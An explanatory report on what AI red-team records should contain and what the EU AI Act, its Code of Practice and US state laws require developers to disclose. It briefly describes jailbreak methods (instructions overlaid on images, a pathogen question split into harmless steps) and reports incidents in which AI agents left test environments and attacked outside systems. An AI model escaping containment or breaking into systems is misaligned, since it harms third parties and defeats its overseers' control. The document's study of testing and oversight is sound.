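# What AI red-team reports are asked to disclose and what developers publish

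## What a red-team report is and what it should record

Red teaming is structured testing in which people or programs try to make an AI system fail or cause harm. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace the name to *Kriegsspiel*, a war game the Prussian army took up in 1812, in which blue pieces stood for its own forces and red pieces for the enemy. In the 1980s the US National Security Agency set up red teams to look for weaknesses in classified computer systems, and AI developers later borrowed the method and the name from computer security.

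A red-team report records who tested an AI system by attacking it, which version they attacked, how they did it, what they found and what the developer then did. Developers usually publish only part of this record, and how much a reader can conclude depends on which parts they publish.

### How an exercise runs

*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI uses outside testers to investigate a possible risk, such as a new model helping somebody write malicious software. The company picks testers suited to the risk, decides which version of the model they will get, and gives them an interface and written instructions. Testers usually record the prompt, the model's reply, the kind of risk, a risk level and their reasons for choosing that level. OpenAI then sorts through their findings and turns some of them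 into tests that it can run again on later models.

*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes a very simple attack that Microsoft's AI red team tried on a model that reads both images and text. The model usually refused typed requests for illegal content but often complied when the testers laid the instructions over a picture.

The testers may be the developer's own staff, outside experts, members of the public or other AI models. *What is Red Teaming?* (2023), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, includes several case studies. More than 50 Microsoft employees from law, policy, engineering and security attacked the Bing Chat assistant in weekly rounds. OpenAI recruited 41 outside researchers and professionals to test GPT-4. Google DeepMind used one language model to write questions for another, Gopher, and collected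 about 500,000 that drew offensive replies. Members of the public tend to take part in organised challenges, where they may by chance find failures that specialists would not think to look for, according to *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025). *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes today's strongest approaches as a mix of automated and handwritten attacks.

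A benchmark puts a fixed set of questions to every model and scores the answers, so that anybody can compare models on the same footing. Red teamers change their attacks as they learn how a particular system behaves, so they can find harms for which nobody had written a question. Bullwinkel and colleagues include among their main lessons that benchmark datasets measure kinds of harm people already know about. Red-team results are harder to interpret, however, because the attacks aren't fixed. Readers can usually look up what a benchmark involved, but for a red-team test the developer has to describe the test along with the result.

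### System cards and their readers

Developers usually publish that description in the system card, which some call a model card, a document released with a model to describe its abilities, tests and safeguards. According to *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), the leading developers have in-house and outside specialists probe a model before release and summarize the findings in the public card. Ahmad and colleagues list what a developer might choose to disclose: the versions tested and when, the categories of testing, the testers' backgrounds, and selected examples that influenced decisions. The list, which they offer only as a set of possibilities, omits the risk levels that testers record.

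Three kinds of reader use a red-team report. Members of the public, and the journalists and researchers who inform them, want to know whether the developer looked seriously for dangers and whether any remain. A regulator has to decide whether the developer met its duties, and can receive details in confidence that would be dangerous to publish. Signatories of the EU's Code of Practice, for example, send a Model Report to the European AI Office. A company that builds on the model needs to know whether the tests apply to its own product. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that the same model could help with creative writing or summarise patient records, and that the second use is far riskier.

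Some of what these readers want is an information hazard, meaning true information that could cause harm if published. The standard example is a little-known jailbreak (a prompt that gets round a model's safeguards). The risk of harm is a good reason to withhold the text of an attack, but a much weaker reason to withhold the number of testers or the days they had.

### The seven fields

Researchers were criticising thin records well before the current rules existed. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) reviewed six publicly reported exercises, including those on Bing Chat, GPT-4 and two versions of Anthropic's Claude, and found no standard for disclosure. Developers had published specific examples of harmful behaviour in only three of the six cases. Every exercise found problems, but none led the developer to hold back the model. The paper called the practice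 "ill-structured" and offered a bank of questions to answer before, during and after an exercise. As the paper acknowledges, six cases drawn from public reports cannot show what companies do privately, but the question bank is still useful.

Its questions, and those others have raised since, fall into seven fields: testers, access, methods, findings, severity, mitigations and remaining risk, and what nobody tested. The EU's Code of Practice, guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and the checklist in *Audit Cards* (2025) call for overlapping information.

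A complete entry on the testers gives their number, their expertise, how many came from outside the company, who paid them and how long they worked. Without these details, a reader cannot tell whether testers who found no problem were capable of finding one. In the exercises that Feffer and colleagues reviewed in 2024, crowdworkers had about 30 to 50 minutes per task, and some kept returning to the kinds of harm that were easiest to produce. Harder ones may have gone untested, which a reader could not learn from the number of testers alone.

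Access means what the testers could reach. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three depths of access. With black-box access, testers send prompts and read the outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words. White-box access opens the whole model and lets testers fine-tune it (train it further). The paper defines three access levels by combining this depth with the information testers receive about the model and the time they have. AL1 is black-box access with minimal information, AL2 is grey-box with substantial information, and AL3 is white-box with comprehensive information.

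The entry also has to state which safeguards were running. Testing a helpful-only model, which the developer trains to follow instructions without refusing, shows what the model can do, while testing the finished product shows what an ordinary user can get out of it. Access labels such as "black-box" are not enough to identify the version tested, because researchers use them differently. Charnock and colleagues treat querying a helpful-only model as black-box access, while *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) puts helpful-only models in a separate category, "outside-the-box" access. A developer does better to state plainly which version the testers had, on what dates, and with which filters on. Without these details, if the testers found nothing, the reader cannot tell whether the model lacks a dangerous ability or a filter hid it.

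Methods include the instructions, the tools, the number of attempts and the amount of elicitation, which is the effort testers make to bring out a model's full ability. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested how much the instructions matter. They took five real sets of red-team instructions and had a language model rewrite each for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, which gave 45 versions. One attacking model then followed every version against five target models, for 22,500 attacks in all. The attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the forbidden behaviour, was 21.7% when the instructions included worked examples and 14.4% when they did not. It was 15.1% when the instructions defined the harm and 18.7% when they left it undefined.

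The evidence on examples and definitions is limited because both came with the original templates, so other differences between the templates may explain part of the gap. A single automated judge also scored every reply. Feffer and colleagues still conclude that a success rate without its instructions is "uninterpretable". That is a little strong for gaps of four to seven percentage points, though they could easily reverse the order of two similar models. Where the exact wording would help an attacker, Feffer and colleagues suggest that developers instead describe features such as its length and whether it contains examples.

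Microsoft's team breaks each finding into the system under test, the person the testers imitated, the techniques they used, the weakness that let the attack work, and its impact. An automated platform can record more. The one in *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) stores the attacking prompt, the reply, a score from 0 to 1 for how fully the model complied, and a link to the whole conversation. A report should also give the number of attempts and successes, because the same prompt may work once and fail the next time. A success rate is hard to interpret unless the report explains what counted as a success. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) that many conclusions from comparing such rates rest on unlike tests or poor measurements.

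Severity is a grade for how much harm a finding could do, usually combined with how likely that harm is. Without grades, a reader cannot tell from a count of findings how many are dangerous and how many are only embarrassing. The entry for a finding should give its grade, the scale used and the rule for applying it. Grading is harder for AI than for ordinary software because, according to Bullwinkel and colleagues, testers often do not know how likely a prompt is to work again, they have little insight into why it worked, and people disagree about what counts as harm. A good entry also includes a baseline, meaning what a motivated person could do without the model, for instance with a search engine. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* notes that red-team reports rarely include one.

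A mitigation, or safeguard, is a measure that reduces a risk found in testing, such as training the model to refuse or filtering its outputs. Residual risk is the risk that remains afterwards. The entry should match each fix to a finding, give results without and with the safeguard (pre-mitigation and post-mitigation results), and list the remaining risks and why the developer accepted them. The red team may not have this information. At Microsoft, the red team identifies risks and the product teams develop the fixes, so a record that ends when testing ends will miss this field.

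Retesting is the part most worth checking. Majumdar and colleagues want developers to verify that a fix has not caused new problems, and *AI Security Priorities* (2026) calls for severity-based deadlines and mandatory retests when red teams attack AI companies' own infrastructure. The residual-risk entry should never be blank. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that if a language model has any chance of producing an output, some sufficiently long prompt will elicit it. Safeguards make attacks harder, and the entry should give a reader some idea of how much harder.

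The last field should record the risk areas, languages, tools and versions that the exercise did not test. Feffer and colleagues (2024) asked developers to name the significant risk areas that their teams knowingly skipped. Without such a list, readers will tend to assume that a risk the report doesn't mention is not a problem. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns against this inference because red teams with limited access or resources often miss flaws. A developer can list only the gaps it knows about, so even a careful entry understates them.

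### One exercise, field by field

Suppose a developer tests a chatbot before release and keeps the following record. The exercise and its numbers are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Testers | 40 people: 15 computer-security specialists and 10 biologists from outside, under contract, and 15 of the developer's staff |
| Access | Two weeks with a pre-release version; refusal training in place, filters on inputs and outputs switched off; no view of the internals |
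| Methods | 6,000 attack attempts in English, some by hand and some with an automated tool: 4,000 on computer security and 2,000 on biology |
| Findings | 300 successful attempts (280 on computer security, 20 on biology), which the testers grouped into 12 findings |
| Severity | 2 critical, 4 high, 6 low, on a scale the developer publishes |
| Mitigations and residual risk | Further training fixed 9 findings (3 high, 6 low), and none recurred on retest. The other 3 (2 critical, 1 high) remain in the model behind a filter; with the filter on, 5 of 100 repeat attempts got through |
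| Not tested | Languages other than English; use of tools, such as running code; chemistry |

If the report left out the list of untested areas, a company planning a Spanish-language assistant that runs code would see 12 findings and a successful retest, but would not learn that nobody had tested the model in Spanish or let it run code.

Delete severity, and the natural headline is nine fixes out of twelve, or 75%. The developer fixed neither of the critical findings.

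Leaving out the access entry hurts the developer in this case, because the 300 successes look like flaws in the released product, which has a filter in front of the model. If the testers had instead worked with the filters on from the start and found very little, the same omission might lead a reader to credit the model with safety that the filter provided.

The overall attack success rate of 5% (300 out of 6,000 attempts) depends on the choices recorded in the methods entry. It combines a 7% rate on computer security with a 1% rate on biology. If the developer had asked for 1,000 attempts on computer security and 5,000 on biology, the same model would have had 70 + 50 = 120 successes, a rate of 2%. The 5% rate is also per attempt, and attackers can try again. If each try has an independent 5% chance of success, an attacker who tries 20 times has a 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, chance of succeeding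 at least once.

The 1% on biology is valuable mainly because ten biologists were there to ask the right questions and recognise a dangerous answer. Forty generalists could have sent the same number of prompts and done neither.

A one-sentence summary that replaces the findings and mitigations can be true without disclosing serious problems. For example, the sentence "Outside experts red-teamed the model before release, and we addressed most of the issues they found" could be true of a model with two critical flaws, a filter that lets through 5 attempts in 100, and an ability to run code that nobody tested.

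## What the EU AI Act and its Code of Practice require developers to document

The European Union's AI Act requires companies that develop the most advanced AI models to test their models by attacking them and to document the tests. Most of that documentation goes to the European AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. A voluntary Code of Practice spells out what the documentation should contain, and companies that follow it give the Office much more detail than they have to publish.

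### The duties in the Act

The Act covers general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, and adds duties for those with "systemic risk". This means a risk of large-scale harm to health, safety, fundamental rights or society from capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train it. The experts who drafted the Code's safety chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would face the extra duties. They warned that the threshold could cover hundreds of models within a few years, in a statement printed with the *Safety & Security Chapter*, a copy of the text hosted by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk.

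Article 53 requires all developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build on the model, and adopt a copyright policy. They must also publish a summary of the content they used for training, as the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* explains. That summary is the only one of these documents that Article 53 requires them to publish, and it does not cover testing.

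Article 55 adds four duties for developers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate the model, which includes conducting and documenting adversarial testing. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and other cyberattacks.

Annex XI lists what the technical documentation must contain. Its Section 2, which applies only to models with systemic risk, requires a detailed description of how the developer evaluated the model, including the results. It separately requires, where applicable, a detailed description of the "measures put in place" for internal or external adversarial testing.

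Taken literally, the item on adversarial testing covers the testing arrangements but not the results. A developer could write that 40 people tested the model for two weeks with an automated tool, and not mention any successful attacks. The item doesn't require success rates, severity grades or a list of untested areas. The phrase "where applicable" is also open to interpretation.

The annex's item on evaluations does require results, and Article 55 treats adversarial testing as part of evaluating a model, so the better reading is that red-team results belong in the file too. But a developer that keeps its red teaming and its evaluations in separate departments, with separate reports, could argue from the text that it may leave the findings out. On either reading, the annex governs a file that the authorities can request, and it doesn't require anyone to publish red-team results.

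### What goes into the Model Report

The Code closes most of that gap for the companies that sign it. The Commission published it on 10 July 2025 in three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Only the safety chapter deals with red teaming, and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called it the clearest account up to then of how the EU expects developers to test frontier models. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission and the AI Board have confirmed that signing and following the Code is an adequate way to show compliance with the Act. But the Code's drafters, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, write in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* that following it is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance.

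The chapter lists red teaming among its examples of model evaluation, so its evaluation requirements apply to any red-team exercise aimed at a systemic risk. Signatories put the results in their Model Report.

Under Measure 7.3, which contains most of the detail, signatories must describe how they ran each evaluation, what tasks it included, how they scored the answers and how they elicited the model's abilities. They must supply all results that help in understanding the systemic risks, and compare scores across model versions and test settings, and with a human baseline if they have one. Under the elicitation rules in Appendix 3.2, testers should at least match the skill and tools of the people likely to misuse the model, and should guard against the model deliberately underperforming.

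Signatories also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. These let the AI Office see what a typical test looked like and whether the scoring was reasonable, but they are unlikely to reveal rare failures. In the invented exercise in the previous section, 20 of 2,000 attacks on biology succeeded. Five random samples from those 2,000 would include a success only about 5% of the time, and the AI Office would need roughly 280 for a 95% chance of seeing one. The Code addresses this by requiring signatories to add any transcript that materially informs the understanding of a risk, and to supply a larger random sample if the AI Office asks. The AI Office's power to ask for more samples is an important check because the signatory decides which transcripts meet that standard.

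The report compares the systemic risks with safeguards in place to the risks with the model "fully elicited". In practice this should resemble a comparison of post-mitigation and pre-mitigation results, although the Code doesn't explicitly say that the fully elicited model must have its safeguards off. Signatories also describe every safety mitigation, how it holds up against attacks such as jailbreaks, and its limitations. Under Measure 7.2, they justify going ahead by explaining why the remaining risk is acceptable, how much safety margin they allowed, and under what foreseeable conditions the argument would no longer hold.

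The Code's requirements are weaker for two of the seven fields. Signatories estimate the probability and severity of harm for each systemic risk, and can do so with a word such as "moderate", but they don't have to grade individual findings. They also don't have to list what nobody tested. They explain their uncertainties and assumptions about how people will use the model, and a careful company would mention gaps there. But a company that skipped attacks in languages other than English, for example, could leave readers to infer this from the description of the tests.

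The chapter also has a narrower scope than many red-team exercises. Signatories must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They consider others, including discrimination and privacy, but report in depth only on those they identify as systemic. A red team's finding that a model gives biased hiring advice might therefore not belong in the Model Report.

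The AI Office receives the report without redactions, apart from any that national security law requires. Under Measure 7.7, the company normally delivers it by the time the model goes on the market. If the Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late, provided it sends an interim version without delay. The interim version covers the reasons for proceeding and any material changes in the risk landscape but can omit the test documentation in Measure 7.3, so the Office may not see that evidence until up to three weeks after release.

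### Who tests, and for how long

Appendix 3.4 describes what internal and external evaluation teams need. Suitable qualifications include a PhD or equivalent experience relevant to the risk, a published and well-regarded evaluation method, or three years' work in a relevant field. The teams should have adequate access, which may include the model's internals and the version with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only model. They should also have enough staff, computing power and engineering support to notice when a software bug or a refusal has lowered a score.

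The appendix gives at least 20 business days as an example of adequate time for most risks and methods, but does not set this as a fixed minimum. The testers in the invented exercise had two weeks, about half that time. The AI Office should be able to spot the shortfall and ask about it, because Measure 7.3 requires signatories to describe the access and other resources that evaluators received.

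Appendix 3.5 requires signatories to have both their own staff and independent external evaluators test the model. The glossary defines evaluators as independent if they have no financial, operational or management dependence on the company and are free from its control in reaching conclusions. Developers often pay outside testers, and a firm that earns nearly all its income from one developer is more dependent than a firm that earns only a tenth from it. The Code does not set a percentage of income at which payment becomes dependence, but it calls for "suitable conflict of interest policies" to manage the problem.

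The Code allows a company to skip external evaluation in two cases. The first is when the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, which requires, among other conditions, that it score no higher on relevant benchmarks, allowing for small differences. The second is when the company searched early for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and found none. In the second case, the company must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

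Measure 7.4 requires the Model Report to include any available reports from external evaluators and to explain why the company chose those evaluators, or justify having none. The evaluators decide whether to publish their findings, and the company can't store or analyse their test prompts and results without permission.

### One finding in three documents

A red-team finding can appear in the Model Report, in a file the company keeps for the AI Office, and in a public summary. The invented exercise shows how much of a finding each one includes. Suppose one of the two critical findings left behind the filter is a way of splitting a question about a dangerous pathogen into harmless-looking steps.

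Because this finding clearly affects the estimate of biological risk, the Model Report to the AI Office should state that testers worked with the filters off, explain how they found the technique and scored the answers, and include at least one transcript. It should also state that 5 of 100 repeat attempts at the unfixed findings got past the filter, and explain why the developer released the model anyway.

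Measure 10.1 requires the company to keep a file with detailed descriptions of its safety mitigations and its evaluations, including their strategies and results. The company must keep the file up to date, hand it over on request, and retain it for at least ten years after the model goes on the market. Annex XI refers to "measures put in place" for adversarial testing, while Measure 10.1 plainly covers the results, since red teaming counts as an evaluation. The company must also track its key decisions about risk, so an official investigating an accident in 2032 could ask who accepted the 5 in 100 and on what grounds.

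Measure 10.2 requires signatories to publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. The summary includes high-level descriptions of the risk assessment results and the mitigations. Signatories may remove anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. The public might therefore learn only that a developer assessed biological risk, judged it acceptable and installed a filter.

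| Field | Model Report, to the AI Office | File, on request | Required public summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testers | Resources of the internal team; why the company chose its outside evaluators, or why it had none | No separate entry | Nothing specific |
| Access | Access given to internal and outside testers; scores across versions | No separate entry | Nothing specific |
| Methods | Tasks, elicitation and scoring | Detailed account of evaluation strategies | Nothing specific |
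| Findings | All relevant results, random samples and any telling transcript | Detailed results | High-level results |
| Severity | Estimate for biological risk as a whole | Key decisions in assessing the risk | At most a general rating |
| Mitigations and residual risk | Risk with safeguards and with full elicitation; limits of the filter; reasons for accepting the rest | Detailed account of the safeguards | High-level account of the safeguards |
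| Not tested | Assumptions and uncertainties, with no list of gaps | No separate entry | Nothing specific |

Measure 10.2 of the Code of Practice doesn't require developers to publish the entries on testers, access, methods and untested areas, and it requires only an outline of the rest. The permission to remove sensitive material explains little of this, since the number of testers and their access are hardly information hazards. Developers can omit those details because the Code sets such a low standard for the summary. Many system cards include more than the Code requires. For a model that counts as similarly safe or safer, the developer doesn't have to publish a summary at all.

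Outside evaluators could publish the details about testers, access and methods that a company's own summary omits, although their reports would come after the model's release. Under Measure 3.5, which covers monitoring after release, signatories commit to giving an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable released version and to the matching version with the fewest safeguards. They also promise not to retaliate against evaluators for publishing, as long as the evaluators follow rules on matters such as user data and responsible disclosure. A company normally can't delay publication for more than 30 business days after learning of a finding.

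### Signatories and public summaries

In September 2026 the Commission's page on the Code listed 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the safety chapter. Many of the others are smaller firms that may never train a model with systemic risk, so the number of signatories is a poor guide to how many Model Reports the AI Office receives. Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai were not listed. Developers who haven't signed must still meet the Act's duties if they offer models with systemic risk in the EU, but they have to show compliance in another way.

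The same page lists no public summaries of Model Reports. The Code suggests that companies publish summaries on their websites and sets no template, so a reader has to look for them company by company. A system card covers much of the same material and could serve as a summary. But if a company published only a system card, readers would be unsure whether the company was meeting Measure 10.2 or following its usual practice, and whether it had removed anything.

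Reviews published by the Future of Life Institute in November 2025 give some evidence of how company practice compares with the Code. They set its text beside public documents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba. *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) names safety frameworks for the first five companies, all dated between April and September 2025. *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) records that, for Claude Sonnet 4.5, outside organisations sent Anthropic summaries of their first findings so that it could try to reproduce them. The organisations worked through an interface set not to store their content, which fits the Code's ban on keeping evaluators' data without permission.

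Elicitation practices are harder to compare. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) notes, in one entry, flexible limits on how much text the model could use in cybersecurity tests and scores based on five attempts per task in weapons-related tests. The Code lists both as ways to bring out a model's abilities, but public documents seldom give enough detail to show whether they match what a determined attacker could do. The reviews also cover models that have since been replaced, and they could draw only on what companies had published, so they can't show what the AI Office received in confidence.

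The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), from March of that year, had 16 commitments for developers of models with systemic risk, and the final version has 10. An assessment of a company against a numbered commitment in the draft may therefore not hold for the final text.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025. Models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. The AI Office can now demand information, test models itself, require companies to reduce risks, fine them up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover, and restrict or recall a model. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission describes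 informal "technical compliance dialogues" as its first tool and says it will use the new powers when these are not enough.

The European Commission used one of its enforcement powers, the power to request information from developers, within weeks of gaining it. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers before the AI Office, dates the first formal requests to 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August and describes two sets of questions. One covered safety, including independent external evaluation and monitoring after release, and the other, sent to more than 30 companies, covered copyright and training data. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reported that the Commission confirmed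 the requests on 1 September but did not name the recipients.

A signatory's Model Report should already describe its outside evaluators and the access they had. The AI Office may have asked about external testing because these reports lacked detail, but it may also have been writing to companies that never signed the Code, or asking about older models that have until 2027 to comply. Without the list of recipients or the replies, an outsider can't tell which explanation is right.

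Meanwhile, incidents over the summer had given the Commission another reason to ask about testing. In July, OpenAI's agents left a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests. The Code separately requires signatories to send the AI Office an initial report within five days of learning that their model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach.

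In September the Commission said it was building its own secure test environments to check the most advanced models without relying only on developers' accounts, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). In October Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, cited a Euronews report that the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, and noted that lawyers disputed how far the Act reaches. The AI Office seems to have been gathering information at that stage. On 9 November Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for digital matters, was still saying that formal investigations could follow, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

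Virkkunen said the companies had answered the August requests and the AI Office was analysing the replies. On 6 November the Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions. Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques* lists them: how many incidents had occurred, which were in Europe, which models caused them, and how the companies had changed their practices. Virkkunen said the companies had filed incident reports, but the Commission lacked a full picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing.

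## United States guidance and state law on publishing test results

Between October 2023 and January 2025, a presidential order required the developers of the largest AI models to report red-team results to the US government. Since the order was revoked, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require developers to publish summaries of some of their tests. In the EU, the regulator receives a detailed report and the public receives an outline, while the three states rely mainly on what companies post on their own websites.

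### The federal duty and its revocation

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), on 30 October 2023. Section 4.2 gave the Department of Commerce 90 days to require reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models", meaning general models that could pose a serious risk to security. According to a chart by the law firm Brownstein, the companies had to report their training activities, who owned and held the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and how the model performed in red-team tests.

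CIO Dive reported that the duty applied only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk, and that a senior official expected it to cover no system then on the market. The duty rested on the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over private industry, according to Covington's *Biden Administration Releases Artificial Intelligence Executive Order* (2023). It required developers to report the results to the government but not to publish them.

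President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. In June 2026 he signed a new one, Executive Order 14409. CIO Dive called this a "striking about-face" and attributed it to the arrival of Anthropic's Mythos model. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes the new order as expanding voluntary national-security oversight of advanced models without requiring a licence or clearance. The new order did not restore the 2023 requirement to hand over red-team results.

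### NIST's voluntary advice

NIST, part of the Department of Commerce, has two guides that are relevant to red-team records. One of them, AI 600-1, is a 2024 guide to the risks of generative AI that links the quality of red-team results to the testers' background and expertise. It also suggests sharing pre-release test results with the people who can approve the release, which a company could do without publishing anything.

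*Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (U.S. AI Safety Institute, January 2025) is the second public draft of AI 800-1, which is about people misusing powerful models, for example to build weapons. In its announcement, NIST calls the contents voluntary best practices and points to a new appendix on ways of measuring misuse risk. Werner (2024), in *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models*, summarised the first draft as urging developers to report regularly on how they manage these risks. A March 2026 update to Werner's article still called the guide a draft, so the January 2025 text is probably the current one.

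A regular report on how a company manages misuse is different from a report on one model. The company could describe its procedures every year without giving the success rate of any attack.

### California's transparency report

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since January 2026. The AGORA database of AI laws reproduces the text as *California SB 53* (2025). The law applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

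Large developers must publish a framework, a standing document on how they handle catastrophic risk. It includes their capability thresholds, how they apply mitigations and review them before release, and how they use third parties to assess risk.

All frontier developers must also publish a transparency report before or at the release of each new or substantially modified model. The report must include the company's website, a way to contact the company, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, and any restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, the extent to which third-party evaluators took part, and any other steps they took under the framework. A system card that includes all this counts as the report.

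SB 53 does not mention red teaming, so red-team results belong in the report only if the exercise was part of an assessment of catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes risks from information that is publicly available in similar form from a source other than an AI model.

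Little of the invented chatbot exercise would have to appear in such a report. The 20 successful attacks on biology probably fall within the definition. Most of the 280 on computer security may not, because the definition covers a model that carries out a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight, not a chatbot that helps somebody write malicious software. The developer could write that its staff and outside specialists assessed biological risk and that the model, with its filter on, stayed below the company's threshold. It would not have to mention the 40 testers, their two weeks, the 6,000 attempts or the 5 in 100 repeat attempts that got past the filter.

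The list of supported languages could falsely reassure readers, because the developer could include Spanish without disclosing that nobody red-teamed the chatbot in Spanish.

The law's ban on misleading statements may do more to discourage a thin summary than its list of required contents. A frontier developer must not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. If the developer of the invented chatbot wrote that it had addressed most of the issues, California's Attorney General could argue that the statement was misleading because both critical findings remained. The developer could reply that the filter was its response to those findings, and that the law exempts statements that are reasonable and made in good faith. It is unclear how a court would decide.

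Only the Attorney General can sue, and the penalty is at most $1 million per violation. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, that is 0.2% of revenue, while the EU's maximum fine of 3% would be $15 million. The penalty section applies only to large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that publishes no report faces no fine under it.

A company does not have to publish a transparency report on a model that it keeps for its own use or shares with outsiders mainly for evaluation. Large developers instead send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. These summaries are exempt from public-records requests.

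### Redactions and omissions

SB 53 allows a developer to redact a published document where necessary to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must describe the kind of information it removed and justify the removal, "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction". It must keep the unredacted information for five years.

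If the same developer wrote up the question-splitting attack on biology and then cut it from the published version, it would have to state that it had removed an attack method for public safety reasons. Readers would then know that testers had found a working attack, but not how to use it. This is a sensible way to handle an information hazard, and it puts very little burden on the developer.

But the rule covers only what a company removes from a document, and SB 53 requires summaries. A developer that leaves the technique, the number of testers or the success rate out of its summary hasn't redacted anything, so it doesn't have to describe or justify the omission, and the five-year duty doesn't apply to that information. A company that writes a full report and redacts parts of it therefore has more to explain than one that writes two vague paragraphs.

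### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed its final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The bill text from the New York State Senate (2026) repeats California's transparency report requirement, redaction rule and ban on misleading statements almost word for word. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* correctly calls the two states' transparency reports identical. It says the same of their frameworks, but New York requires the framework to describe the company's practices "in detail", and California's text lacks those words.

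New York has a higher maximum penalty for repeat violations, at $3 million compared with $1 million for a first violation. The larger difference for red-team reporting is that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can write rules, and the Act lets it consider "additional reporting or publication requirements". The office could, for example, require developers to state what access their testers had, without a new law. California's Department of Technology will review SB 53 every year, but only to recommend changes to the definitions of who and what the law covers, not to the contents of the transparency report.

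Illinois's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, requires the same transparency report. It also requires large developers to provide their summaries in a machine-readable format "to facilitate verification of model claims". This would make it easier to compare many reports by computer, but it would not make vague summaries more informative.

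Lawyers differ on when the Illinois transparency report becomes due. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* puts the start of transparency reporting a year later. The statute applies the 2028 date to the framework and the audit and gives no separate date for the transparency report, so 2027 looks like the better reading. A large developer could still argue that it can't summarise assessments made under a framework that Illinois does not yet require. California will usually require the same summaries from that developer anyway.

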